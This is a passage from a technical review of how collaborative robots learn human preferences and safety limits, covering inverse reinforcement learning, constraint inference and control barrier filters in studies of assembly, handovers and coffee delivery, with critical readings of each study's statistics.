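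With random weights on the same six features, the program still predicted 82.8% of actions. The learned weights did better by a statistically significant margin, but that margin amounts to about two-thirds of an action over 17 steps. Most of the accuracy came from the choice of features and from the shrinking number of options as the assembly progressed. Learning helped more at the first step, where the program was right for 11 of the 19 people and a random choice among three actions would be right for about 6.

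### From predictions to a robot that fetches parts

In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), a real robot arm moved towards the parts it predicted the person would need and asked for confirmation before delivering them. The program updated the weights whenever a prediction was wrong. The 18 participants, again graduate students, also worked with a robot that waited for commands.

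Fourteen of the participants preferred the robot that predicted. Waiting time fell by about 9 seconds, or 5%, but total assembly time did not change significantly. In a later analysis of the recordings, accuracy was 81.8% with both the practice task and the updates, 79.2% with updates alone and 76.9% with the practice task alone, so correcting the robot during the real job improved accuracy more than practice did.

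The choice of practice task also matters, because many weights can explain the same demonstration. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) score each candidate practice task by how often the weights that explain a person's behaviour there would also reproduce her behaviour in the real task. In a low-scoring task, all the actions that shared a tool also shared a part, so the program couldn't infer whether a person wanted to keep the same tool or the same part. Among 19 people, a higher-scoring task raised accuracy from 75% to 81%.

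### A worry about propellers

One participant's behavior in the 2021 study shows where constraint inference could help. The program predicted that he would screw on the propeller hub at the fifth step, but he left it until the end. The researchers suspect from his written answers that he thought the propellers might break during the remaining work, a worry that none of the six features could represent.

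The 2023 system can add a feature to its reward. If an action comes more than three steps earlier or later than predicted, the robot asks the person to choose from a list of possible reasons. In a follow-up with ten people, this raised accuracy from 71% to 84%. A designer could put "fragile part" on that list, but it would be just one more weighted feature in the reward, so a strong preference for keeping the same tool could outweigh it.

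Constraint inference would instead look for a rule such as "no propeller hub before the wing is in place". It needs a known reward, which the practice task provides, but one assembly isn't enough evidence. If the participant would fit the hub early half the time without such a rule, he would still fit it after the wing in five assemblies in a row 1 time in 32, so it would take about five such assemblies to make chance an unlikely explanation.

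Pooling the 19 recordings would be quicker, but Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would then discard the rule, because it drops any constraint that even one demonstration breaks, and another participant fitted the hub at the fifth step. The demonstrations would therefore have to come from one cautious person, or from workers who all know that the part is fragile. They would also have to include assemblies in which fitting the hub early saves effort, because otherwise waiting is not evidence of a rule.

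### Predicting intentions and leaving safety to a separate controller

*Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps prediction and safety in separate parts of the system. Its example is engine assembly, where a worker has to reach several sides of an object too heavy to turn by hand. In the laboratory version, a Kinova arm held and turned a container while a person pushed 12 blocks through holes in its four sides.

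A small neural network classifies which block the person is reaching for from his movements. It learned from labelled recordings, not through IRL, of only two people doing the task twice each. To extend this data, a program searched for small changes to the recordings that would make the network misclassify them, and experts checked the labels. The arm shows the side of the container that fits the block the person is reaching for, so he can choose the order of the sides. A task graph that the designers prepared in advance tracks progress so that the arm shows a new side only when the current one is finished.

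A safety controller then checks each movement. Its limits come entirely from the designers. The right hand and forearm may come close to the robot because they insert the blocks, but the rest of the body has to stay at least 0.35 m away. The controller calculates

$$\Phi=d_{\min}^2-D^2-\lambda\dot D$$

where D is the measured distance, Ḋ is its rate of change (negative when the gap is closing) and d_min is 0.35 m. The state counts as safe while Φ is zero or less. If the planned acceleration would make Φ positive at the next step, the controller substitutes the nearest acceleration that wouldn't.

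The term λḊ makes the arm slow down before it reaches the margin. The researchers tune λ. With an illustrative value of 0.5, the rule gives these limits:

| Distance from the head | Fastest permitted closing speed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.74 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.26 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.08 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0 |

With this division of labour, a wrong guess about the next block wastes time but doesn't change the clearance. In one test, a person reached for a block while the arm was still moving towards him, and the arm broke off its approach and moved sideways. In another, the arm moved away from a worker who leaned his head towards it.

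Five people took part, including the two who had supplied the training data, and each did the task twice. They finished in 66.3 seconds on average, compared with 77.8 seconds when they had to command the arm themselves. Liu and colleagues report no collisions and say the system guarantees safety. Ten trials can't establish that, and the controller depends on the accuracy of the camera software that locates the person's body. The planning stage is weaker still, since it requires only that the expected distance be at least 0.35 m. If the software estimates that a head is equally likely to be 0.20 m or 0.60 m away, the plan passes because the average is 0.40 m, and the safety controller has to catch the error later.

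Constraint inference could replace the assumption that everyone inserts blocks with the right hand. This arm would retreat whenever a left-handed worker reached for the container, as it did when a participant tried to touch it with his left hand. Suitable demonstrations would show a person holding a light container for left-handed and right-handed workers. The holder would need a reason to come close, such as a nearer hole being easier to fill. The recordings would also have to show who moved closer. If a worker leans in until his face is 20 cm from the container while the holder stays still, a learner given only distances will infer that 20 cm is acceptable.

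### Picking a screw out of someone's palm

Both assembly systems try to avoid most contact, but in *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the robot takes small objects such as screws from a person's open palm, so its gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. The robot learns its approach by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. Its designers set the force limit at 50 N, well below the 140 N in the industrial table for a trapped hand.

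The limit enters training through the reward. The robot earns 500 points for reaching the object, plus a safety term that depends on the contact force F. The published formula has one case for forces up to 50 N and another for higher forces, but both simplify to 50 − F. Nothing special happens at the limit. The final version doubles this term, so apart from smaller terms for smoothness and step size, the scores are as follows:

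| Contact force | Safety term | Total with the 500-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N | +80 | 580 |
| 50 N | 0 | 500 |
| 60 N | −20 | 480 |
| 300 N | −500 | 0 |

This reward makes the limit a penalty rather than a constraint. It is higher for a gentle pickup than for one that breaks the limit, but lowest for failing to pick up the screw.

In practice, the training still produced mostly gentle contacts. The simulator represented the hand as a flat plate with a mass of 0.5 kg. A policy that earned points only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated runs. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and the final combination of terms brought it to 0.2%. Mulkana and colleagues compared that version with two standard methods that treat the limit as a bound on average cost, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and SAC-Lagrangian:

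| | Successful pickups | Violation rate | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 0.20% | 9.9 N |
| CPO | 33.3% | 2.41% | 6.1 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 0.20% | 14.8 N |

ContactRL succeeded far more often, but it was no safer than SAC-Lagrangian by this measure. The violation rate is also uncertain, because the paper reports one violation in 1,000 test episodes, which would be 0.1%, not 0.2%. At 60 handovers an hour, a rate of 0.2% would mean one excessive contact about every eight hours.

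### What the energy shield guarantees

For the real robot, the researchers added a safety filter based on a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is in a safe state. Here it is the energy budget that remains:

$$h=E_{\max}-\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,\qquad E_{\max}=0.30\text{ J},\quad m=0.93\text{ kg}$$

If the policy outputs a speed that would make h negative, the filter keeps the direction and reduces the speed. These values cap the speed at 0.80 m/s. A second filter smooths jitter in the commands.

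The energy cap does not ensure that the force stays below 50 N, although the paper concludes that it does. In the collision model behind the industrial speed limits, with a free hand of 0.5 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, an impact at 0.80 m/s produces about 125 N. The speed would have to be below about 0.32 m/s to keep the force under 50 N. The cap also doesn't limit the force of slow pressing, because an arm that pushes a hand steadily against a table has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it pushes.

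The measured forces were much lower than either figure. Twelve healthy volunteers each held out five objects in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 trials. The force stayed below 10 N in all trials and below 7 N in 95% of them, and most peaks were under 3 N. Screws and cylinders led to higher forces than cubes.

These are the strongest results with people in this group of studies, but the researchers had told the volunteers to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot complete the pickup. In a separate accuracy test, only half of the arm's reaches ended within 1 cm of the target. All the handovers used both the learned policy and the filter, so they don't show how much each contributed. The 360 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.8%. The analysis of how objects and positions affected the force has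 degrees of freedom that match eight participants instead of twelve.

### Could people demonstrate a force limit?

Some volunteers consistently allowed higher forces than others, which Mulkana and colleagues attribute to hand position and personal comfort. A fixed limit of 50 N does not account for these differences, but constraint inference might learn them from people taking objects from each other's palms.

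Describing those limits fully would take more than a single number for force. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines safe contact by the size of the force, how fast it rises and its total effect over time, with separate limits for delicate areas. The recordings would therefore have to come from force sensors on the hand as well as a camera. The paper also notes that good data on failures and near misses in contact tasks are scarce, so a learner would have to rely mainly on safe examples.

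Researchers probably couldn't learn a force limit from safe examples of this task. Picking up a screw takes little force and pressing harder doesn't help, so a person who presses with 3 N may be respecting a limit of 5 N or 50 N, or may have no limit in mind. A limit on approach speed would be easier to learn, because a faster approach saves time and a person who slows down near the palm gives up that saving. To learn about force, researchers would need a task where more force helps, such as pulling a tool from a firm grip.

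The other person's behaviour also makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two robots that carry an object together, one of which has a hidden limit on its movement. The other robot may compensate so well that the limit is hard to see in the first robot's actions. Ye and colleagues therefore judge each possible limit by how well it explains the actions of both robots. In a handover, a giver who lifts her palm to meet the gripper compensates in a similar way, so the recordings should include her movements too. Ye and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, without people.

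### Evidence from factories

None of these systems has been shown to learn a safety constraint from workers on a production line. Ford supported the co-assembly project, which was modeled on engine assembly, but its participants put blocks into a container in a laboratory. Most participants in the IRL studies were students.

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since January 2025 on inverse constrained reinforcement learning from worker demonstrations in industrial collaboration returned seven results. None of their titles or excerpts described a factory deployment or a production-line trial. Manufacturers may still have tried the method, since the search didn't cover news reports, company websites or older papers.

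A practical obstacle to learning from people is that a factory may have nobody who does the robot's job. In conventional engine assembly, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a fixture holds the engine while the worker turns it or walks around it. No colleague holds the engine clear of the worker's head, so a robot has no human behaviour from which to infer the right clearance. Someone would first have to demonstrate the task by guiding the robot's arm by hand or by remote control.

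## A person and a robot handling the same object

When a person and a robot hold the same panel, the robot's movements also move the person's arm. If the robot lifts its end too high, the worker at the other end has to raise her shoulder, even if the robot stays far from her face. The robot therefore needs an estimate of how far she can or will move. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) describes a method that learned such limits from three people in an experiment at ETH Zurich. Most constraint inference methods need a known reward, but this one learns a person's limits and the weights of her cost function from the same recordings.

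### How the method finds a limit

The method assumes that people move so as to minimise a total cost, such as a weighted sum of their distance from a target and the effort of moving. It also needs equations of motion.

In principle, the total cost keeps accumulating indefinitely, because the worker continues to hold the panel after she has turned it, but a recording lasts only a few seconds. Menner and colleagues deal with this by using Bellman's principle of optimality, which means that every segment of a best path is itself the best path between its two ends. For example, if the quickest drive from Paris to Rome passes through Milan, its first part is the quickest drive from Paris to Milan. The program can therefore take any segment of a movement, fix the measured postures at its start and end, and treat the movement between them as the lowest-cost path.

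Finite-horizon methods leave the final state unconstrained, as if the task ended when the recording did. If the person is still working towards the target at that point, their effort seems to serve no purpose, and the program may distort the weights to account for it.

Next, the program computes candidate limits. Every recorded posture must have been allowed, so the program finds the smallest flat-sided shape without dents that contains all the data, called a convex hull. Each side of the hull becomes a candidate. For a single quantity such as the elbow angle, the candidates are the lowest and highest recorded values. The data always touch these candidates, so touching one is not evidence that the limit is real.

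The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a best path has to satisfy, separate the limits that shaped the movement from those that merely surround it. A limit's multiplier λ is zero wherever the path stays clear of the limit. Where the path touches it, λ can act like a force that cancels any saving in cost still available beyond it:

$$\nabla_U\Big[\text{cost}(U)+\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{i,j}\,C_j(x_i,u_i)+\nu^{\top}(x_e-x_{\text{end}})\Big]=0,\qquad \lambda_{i,j}\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_{i,j}\,C_j(x_i,u_i)=0$$

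U is the sequence of movement commands u_i, and x_i is the posture at step i. Candidate limit j is written as C_j ≤ 0. The term with ν holds the final posture x_e at its measured value.

Suppose a person's cost is (u − 8)² and she chooses u = 5. The slope of the cost there is 2 × (5 − 8) = −6, so she would lower her cost by increasing u. Only a limit at 5, with a multiplier of 6, explains why she stopped. If her cost were (u − 5)², the slope at 5 and the multiplier would both be zero, even though 5 is still the highest recorded value. One measurement isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a whole movement can be if the same weights have to account for many moments and the person is away from any limit at some of them.

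The program adds up each candidate limit's multipliers over the segment and keeps the limit if the total reaches a threshold. If the total is zero, the movement would have been the same without that limit. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood-based method instead uses how often an unconstrained person would have crossed the limit.

Real recordings never satisfy the conditions exactly, so the program searches for the weights and multipliers that minimize the squared violation. If the cost is linear in its weights, this problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

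### A pendulum with a torque limit

Menner and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. Its motor could apply at most 5 Nm of torque in either direction, and the demonstrations came from an optimal controller that stayed within this limit.

When the cost function was simple, the shortest-path method recovered the true weights from about the first half-second of movement. Two finite-horizon methods failed to recover them even from long recordings.

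A second test used two-second segments with different starting times. In segments that began before 0.96 s, the torque reached 5 Nm, and the upper limit had a positive multiplier. In later segments, the torque stayed below 5 Nm. The program still proposed a candidate limit at the highest torque in the segment, but its multiplier was zero, so the program correctly rejected it. The torque never came near −5 Nm in any segment, so the data gave no evidence of the lower limit, even though that limit also applied.

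A zero multiplier therefore doesn't prove that a direction is unconstrained. A planner that assumed it did might command −6 Nm from the motor, which the motor would fail to deliver. The mistake is more serious with a person's shoulder, because a robot holding the other end of the object may be strong enough to carry out the movement.

Without candidate constraints, the program learned the wrong cost weights from the early segments of the pendulum task, because it could only treat the capped torque as a choice rather than a limit. This reverses the error described in earlier sections, where a wrong reward leads to a wrong constraint.

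A learner can identify a limit on a single torque from one moment when a demonstration reaches it, but it needs more evidence for limits that combine several joints. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) proves a condition for recovering limits with flat boundaries exactly. The learner needs as many linearly independent states on the boundary as the state has dimensions, and it must know which states those are and how many limits exist. For an arm described by four joint angles, the learner would need four linearly independent postures exactly at the limit, and people who dislike those postures will rarely demonstrate them.

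When the learner lacks this knowledge, Papadimitriou and Li alternate between estimating the multipliers and estimating the limit, adding one limit at a time. The limits don't have to be sides of a shape around the data, but the method assumes a known cost function and linear equations of motion. They tested it only in simulation.

### Three people and a jointed object

In the ETH experiment, a KUKA arm held one end of a chain of three light wooden links, and a person held a cardboard handle at the other end. The robot moved its end to disturb the chain and then stopped. The person then turned two of the chain's joints back to target angles shown by markers on the links. The researchers asked people to move only while the robot stood still, so the person and the robot never moved the object at the same time.

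Motion-capture sensors recorded three shoulder angles, the elbow angle and the object's four joints. A brace restricted the wrist. Each person made 15 movements, and the program learned from the first 1.2 seconds of each, about 60% of the movement. After that, people made small corrections around the target, which don't fit the assumption of a planned best path. The practical benefit of the shortest-path step is that it lets the program learn from part of a movement.

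The cost function penalised errors in the two target angles and the speed of the arm's joints. Candidate limits covered the angle, speed and acceleration of the shoulder and elbow. For each movement, the researchers learned a model from the person's other 14 movements and compared the model's prediction with the recording. The table gives the average error over all eight joint angles.

| | Own model, no limits | Own model, with limits | Other two people's models | Shoulder-angle multiplier |
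|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° | 3.23° and 2.39° | 22.8 |
| Person 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° | 3.99° and 3.59° | 11.5 |
| Person 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° | 2.22° and 1.91° | 3.5 |

Adding limits reduced the error by 17% to 25%. The shoulder's angle, speed and acceleration passed the threshold of 0.001 in all three people, and none of the elbow's did.

The contrast between shoulder and elbow accelerations may depend on the units, which affect the size of the multipliers. Two people's elbow accelerations had multipliers of about 0.0009 and 0.0007, just under the threshold. If the researchers worked in radians, the same fit in degrees, with the cost scaled by the same rule, would have made every multiplier about 57 times larger, and both elbow accelerations would have counted as limited. The shoulder-angle result doesn't depend on the units, because the elbow-angle multipliers were exactly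 zero.

The predictions were also easier to make than the small errors suggest. Menner and colleagues computed them by solving the shortest-path problem, which uses the measured posture at the end of the 1.2 seconds, so the model only had to fill in the path between two known postures. A robot that shares a load would also have to predict the final posture. The paper doesn't compare the model with a simple smooth curve between the two postures, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the learned cost function.

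### Whose limits are they?

Each person's movements were predicted best by the model trained on that person. For person 1, the other models' errors were three to four times as large. For person 3, the error was 1.56° with their own model and 1.91° with the best of the others, a small difference given that errors varied by 0.8° or more between movements.

Menner and colleagues conclude that the models are individual, and the results support that for these three people. But they exchanged whole models, so the comparison can't show whether people differed in their limits or in their costs. The costs certainly differed, as the weights on missing the target were around 10⁻² for person 1 and 10⁻⁶ for person 3. Exchanging only the limits while keeping each person's own cost would have isolated the effect of the limits.

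The results from three subjects show that one person's model can fit another person badly, which is a good reason not to give a robot a single model of "the human". But three people are too few to show how limits vary across a workforce. If three randomly chosen people all had shoulder limits that affect this task, the true share of people with such limits could still be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). The paper doesn't report the subjects' age, height or health. Its 15 movements also can't show whether a person's limits stay the same when she is tired, and a patient's limits may change from week to week.

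It is also unclear whether a learned shoulder limit is the end of the joint's range, the point where raising the arm becomes uncomfortable, or just the edge of what the task required. Because the candidate limits come from the person's other movements, they could improve predictions even if they only reflect habits. A better test would set a target that is easier to reach by raising the shoulder past the limit. If the person still stayed within the limit, it would be more than a habit.

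The difference matters because a robot that pushes a person's joint past its range can injure it, whereas overriding a habit is a nuisance. The ETH robot didn't act on the learned models, so the experiment provides no evidence about safety.

### Sensitivity to noise

The method above keeps the noisy recording as it is and looks for weights that make the recording violate the KKT conditions as little as possible. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) doubt that this approach is reliable, and argue in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* that nobody should use it in its current form. They cite earlier work in which noise of only 0.1° in the joint angles led to large errors in both the weights and the predicted path.

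Their alternative lets the path differ from the recording. The program searches for weights and a clean path that together satisfy the conditions exactly, and picks the pair whose path is closest to the recording. An established approach does this with two nested searches, solving the whole movement problem again for each set of weights it tries. The new version combines the two searches, which cut the average computing time from 8.2 to 0.55 seconds.

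Bečanović and colleagues tested the program on a simulated arm with two joints, adding between 0.1° and 10° of noise to each. Few noise levels led to large errors in the weights, and the error in the path grew in proportion to the noise. The program sometimes recovered nearly the right path with the wrong weights. The researchers attribute this to overlapping costs, such as those on joint speed and jerk, which lead to similar movements. A good prediction of the path is therefore weak evidence that the program has found what the person cares about.

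The ETH study uses the kind of method that Bečanović and colleagues criticise, but Menner and colleagues took some precautions. They filtered the recordings and left out the final part of each movement, where noise was large compared with the motion. Bečanović and colleagues also complain that researchers rarely use the learned weights to generate movements and compare them with human data, but Menner and colleagues did use their learned models to predict movements that the program hadn't seen. This test makes the predictions more credible than the individual weights and multipliers. Since the multipliers determine which limits the program keeps, the list of limits deserves the same caution as the weights.

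The new method can't replace the old one for constraint inference because it leaves out limits such as "the shoulder angle must stay below 90 degrees". Bečanović and colleagues omitted them because they are mathematically awkward, and argue that people normally move well within their limits. If that were true of the ETH task, the shoulder limits learned there would reflect habits or stand in for something missing from the cost, such as discomfort that grows as the arm rises. The improved predictions don't show whether the learned limits are physical. Testing that would require measuring each person's range of motion and comparing it with those limits.

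### Learning preferences while sharing a load

A robot can also adapt to its partner without inferring any constraints, as in all four studies in *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation* (van der Spaa, 2024). The studies examine what a robot can learn about a person's posture and preferences from very few examples.

In the first study, a person and a two-armed mobile robot together rotated a 10 kg box by 180 degrees. A program used about 90 seconds of motion capture to learn which full-body posture each person adopts for given hand positions. It then planned the robot's and the person's grips to lower a standard ergonomic risk score, in which 8 or more means high risk. People following this plan spent an average of 5.9% of the time at high risk, compared with 17.7% under a plan that only minimised time. Only four people took part, and the results varied so much between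 them that the standard deviations were as large as the averages.

The ergonomic score came from a published table, not from the participants, and van der Spaa found signs that many people don't prefer the postures it rates as best. The planner can also reject any posture above a chosen score, although the experiments didn't use this option. A shoulder limit from the ETH method could serve the same purpose for a particular person, if someone first checked the directions in which the data give no evidence.

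For the second study, van der Spaa and her co-authors used IRL to learn how 14 people wanted a Panda arm to carry tomatoes around an obstacle. A user corrected the robot by guiding its arm along a better path, and the program updated its weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,[\Phi(\text{user's path})-\Phi(\text{robot's path})]$$

Φ adds up features along a path, such as height above the table and distance from the obstacle. α sets the size of the update. If the user's path runs higher than the robot's, the weight on height goes up. The program planned the path first and the speed afterwards, because planning both at once caused side effects. For example, a user who liked fast motion would have got a longer path.

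Most users were satisfied after one demonstration, even when the start, goal or obstacle moved. But collision avoidance was just another weighted term in the plan, so with a strong preference for staying close to the obstacle, the best-scoring path could be one that briefly hit it. Raising the collision weight interfered with the other preferences. A hard constraint would have removed that conflict, as it does for the wrench and the worker's face.

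The third study was about how a robot should yield when its partner disagrees. The arm is pulled toward its planned path as if by a spring with a stiffness of at most 600 N/m, so holding it 5 cm off course takes up to about 30 N. If the force on the gripper exceeds a threshold, the stiffness falls gradually until the person can move the arm freely and demonstrate something else. If the person stops resisting before then, the stiffness rises again.

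Five people used this controller to teach the arm where to place a cup. When the arm started moving unexpectedly, the less experienced users tended to let go or not resist right away, and the robot treated this as agreement. The controller can also treat a helpful push as disagreement, because it responds only to the size of a push and not its direction.

In the last study, people and a Panda arm moved a clothes hanger together. The robot had to infer where each person wanted to put the hanger and how they preferred to move it there. After each attempt, it used IRL to update its model of the person's reward. It took fewer wrong actions than a robot that only imitated its partner, and users trusted it more. The study tested a harder task, moving a wheel, only in simulation.

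The updates in the clothes-hanger study corrected for the robot's influence on the person's actions. The ETH researchers avoided this influence by keeping their robot still while people moved. A robot that learned limits during shared handling would need a similar correction, because a person who lets the robot lift her arm to shoulder height hasn't shown that she finds that height acceptable.

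## A robot taught by non-experts to handle coffee near a person

A safety limit is hard to learn from people's normal movements, which may rarely come close to it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, avoid this problem by asking people to show a robot what is too close. In their method, SECURE, a person guides the robot's arm through a task, such as placing a cup of coffee on a table. The person then holds their own arm near the stationary robot, at some distances they consider safe and others they consider nearly dangerous. A neural network learns the boundary between the two, and a safety filter uses this boundary to check the actions of a policy learned from the task demonstrations.

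SECURE therefore learns a constraint from examples that people label on both sides of the limit. Unlike constraint inference, it doesn't look for shortcuts that people avoided, and the labels let it find the limit without a known reward.

### How a barrier function limits speed

The filter uses a control barrier function h(x), like the energy budget of the robot that picked screws out of people's palms. The function is negative only when the state x is unsafe. Checking only whether the next state is safe isn't enough, because the arm could reach the boundary at full speed and be unable to stop. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

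$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h,\qquad \kappa>0$$

The further the robot is from the boundary, the faster h may fall. At the boundary, h may not fall at all. To see why this keeps h from becoming negative, multiply h by e^{κt} and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\kappa t}h\right)=e^{\kappa t}\left(\dot h+\kappa h\right)\ge 0$$

The product e^{κt}h never decreases, so h(t) is always at least h(0)e^{−κt}. If h starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative. Engineers call a safe set with this property forward invariant. Yang and colleagues use a more general condition, in which any strictly increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0 can replace κh.

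Suppose the robot's hand carries a cup towards a person and has to stay at least 0.30 m away from her. If d is the distance between them, h = d − 0.30. While she keeps still and the hand approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ κ(d − 0.30). With κ set at 2 per second, a policy that always commands 0.50 m/s gets these results:

| Distance | h | Fastest permitted approach | Speed after filtering |
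|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A standard filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, as Zhang and Tron (2026) explain in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*. If the command at 0.40 m also includes a sideways speed of 0.30 m/s, the filter leaves that speed unchanged because the sideways motion doesn't bring the hand closer.

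The example assumes that the hand can change speed instantly. A hand that enters at 0.80 m moving at the full 1.00 m/s would have to start braking at 2 m/s² to follow the limit, so engineers have to choose a κ that suits the arm's brakes.

### What the teachers have to demonstrate

SECURE needs both safe and unsafe examples, but Yang and colleagues don't want people to risk injury providing the unsafe ones, so they ask for "near-dangerous" states instead. These must completely surround the dangerous states, so that the robot can't reach danger without passing through them. A barrier that keeps the robot out of the near-dangerous states then keeps it out of the dangerous ones too.

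The network h_ω learns by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\omega)=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{safe}}\max(-h_\omega(s),0)+\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{near-dangerous}}\max(h_\omega(s),0)$$

The first sum penalises negative values for safe states, and the second penalises positive values for near-dangerous ones. SECURE counts every state in the task demonstrations as safe, so a careless demonstration can teach it a bad limit.

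For the coffee task, each person guided the robot arm through five demonstrations. The researchers replayed the movements, paused the robot at four points and asked the person to show safe and unsafe positions for their own arm. The person also tilted the gripper to show which cup angles were safe and which might spill the coffee. This produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person in less than an hour.

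### How SECURE chooses an action

In its full form, SECURE learns the policy with adversarial IRL (AIRL). One network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's, and the policy earns a higher reward for steps that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. The barrier and the policy learn separately, and the filter acts when the robot chooses an action, so it doesn't make the policy itself safer. When the researchers trained the barrier and the policy together in a simulated driving task, 77.7% of runs were dangerous, compared with 3.3% for separate training.

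At each step, the filter draws a batch of possible actions from the policy and uses a model of the robot's motion to predict the state s′ that each would lead to. It accepts an action if

$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}+\alpha(h(s))\ge 0$$

This is the earlier condition for a controller that acts in steps of length Δt. If more than 10% of the actions pass, the filter averages those that do, which keeps the result close to the policy's goal. But an average of safe actions can be unsafe. If some move the arm to the left of a person's elbow and others to the right, the average might move it straight into the elbow. The filter therefore also checks the average and, if it fails, uses the accepted action closest to it.

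If too few actions pass, the filter draws a new batch with more variation along the directions that seem unsafe, but keeps the centre of the distribution unchanged to preserve the policy's aim. In the driving task, a search took 0.061 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.162 seconds. With a spread that large, some searches must have taken longer than 0.2 seconds, the interval between commands on the researchers' real arm.

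### Results in simulation and with a knife

Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with AIRL and behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward. In one simulated task, a car had to reach a target among 16 randomly moving cars. In the other, a robot arm had to push a tall block without knocking it over. Each method had ten training runs, with 100 test episodes. The researchers also tested a real robot arm that cut tofu while a person's arm got in its way, with ten episodes per method. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, followed by the percentage of dangerous ones.

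| Task | Behaviour cloning | AIRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 17.9 / 65.7 | 46.8 / 75.4 | 49.2 / 4.2 |
| Pushing a block | 22.7 / 72.3 | 52.9 / 31.3 | 96.6 / 0.0 |
| Cutting tofu | 70 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 90 / 0 |

SECURE had significantly fewer dangerous episodes than AIRL in both simulations (Mann–Whitney test, p < 0.001). The test statistic was zero, so even SECURE's worst training run was safer than AIRL's best. SECURE also succeeded significantly more often at pushing the block. In the driving task, the two methods' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other (equivalence test).

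The differences are large, but neither baseline had a safety filter or any examples labelled as dangerous. The tests show that a filter helps, but they don't show that a learned filter is better than one with a preset distance. In the driving task, a program even used a preset distance to generate the near-dangerous examples.

The tofu test more closely resembles work with people, but roboticists provided the demonstrations and used their own arms for the near-dangerous examples. Although there was no contact in ten episodes, the true contact rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence), which would be unacceptable for a robot holding a knife.

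### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

For the user study, Yang and colleagues recruited ten men and two women to teach a seven-joint Kinova arm. In a second session, each participant reached for one of four books and turned to certain pages while the arm placed the coffee nearby.

The researchers wanted to know whether a robot should learn from one person or from everyone. They trained policies and barriers on either the participant's own data or all the participants' data, which gave four combinations. Each participant tried every combination three times, for 144 episodes in total, and rated the robot after each one. The table shows the average ratings, with standard errors in brackets.

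| Policy data | Barrier data | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 (5.35) | 31.3 (3.31) | 33.2 (2.92) |
| Own | Everyone's | 77.1 (4.61) | 33.3 (2.74) | 35.4 (2.14) |
| Everyone's | Own | 81.6 (5.68) | 35.4 (2.20) | 36.4 (1.83) |
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 73.6 (5.72) | 35.3 (2.48) | 35.8 (2.04) |

A shared policy with a personal barrier had the highest average on all three measures. People may agree on how to place a cup but differ in how much room they want, which would explain this result. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and the paper doesn't name the test it used. With a policy trained only on the participant's own data, the personal barrier scored lower than the shared one.

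The participants' comments give some support to using personal barriers. One said that his own barrier matched his comfort zone exactly. Another said that the shared barrier avoided him even from far away, and a third felt that the robot was aiming the cup at his face when it used the shared barrier. More data of the same kind would not have solved the third person's problem. The camera system tracked only the wrist and elbow, to locate the forearm, so the barrier could not take the position of the face into account.

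The study shows that people without robotics training can provide the data SECURE needs, and participants rated the resulting robot fairly well. It doesn't show that the filter made the robot safer, because every condition included a filter. The paper also bases its claim of safe operation on the ratings and gives no count of contacts or spills. The study doesn't test IRL with users, because its policies came from behaviour cloning.

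*Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in a racing simulator, shows how researchers could isolate the filter's effect. Its 83 participants included a control group with no filter. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help wouldn't affect one group more than another.

Preset limits can also work well in this kind of task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a robot delivered a cup of sugar, used in place of water, beside a person who was looking at a phone and ignoring the robot. It had no collisions in 25 trials and spilled the sugar in at most one. A neural network estimated the distance to the person's body, but the researchers set the minimum distances themselves. The robot relied on motion capture for the person's position, and the researchers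 list perfect perception among the requirements for safety.

### What happens if the barrier is wrong

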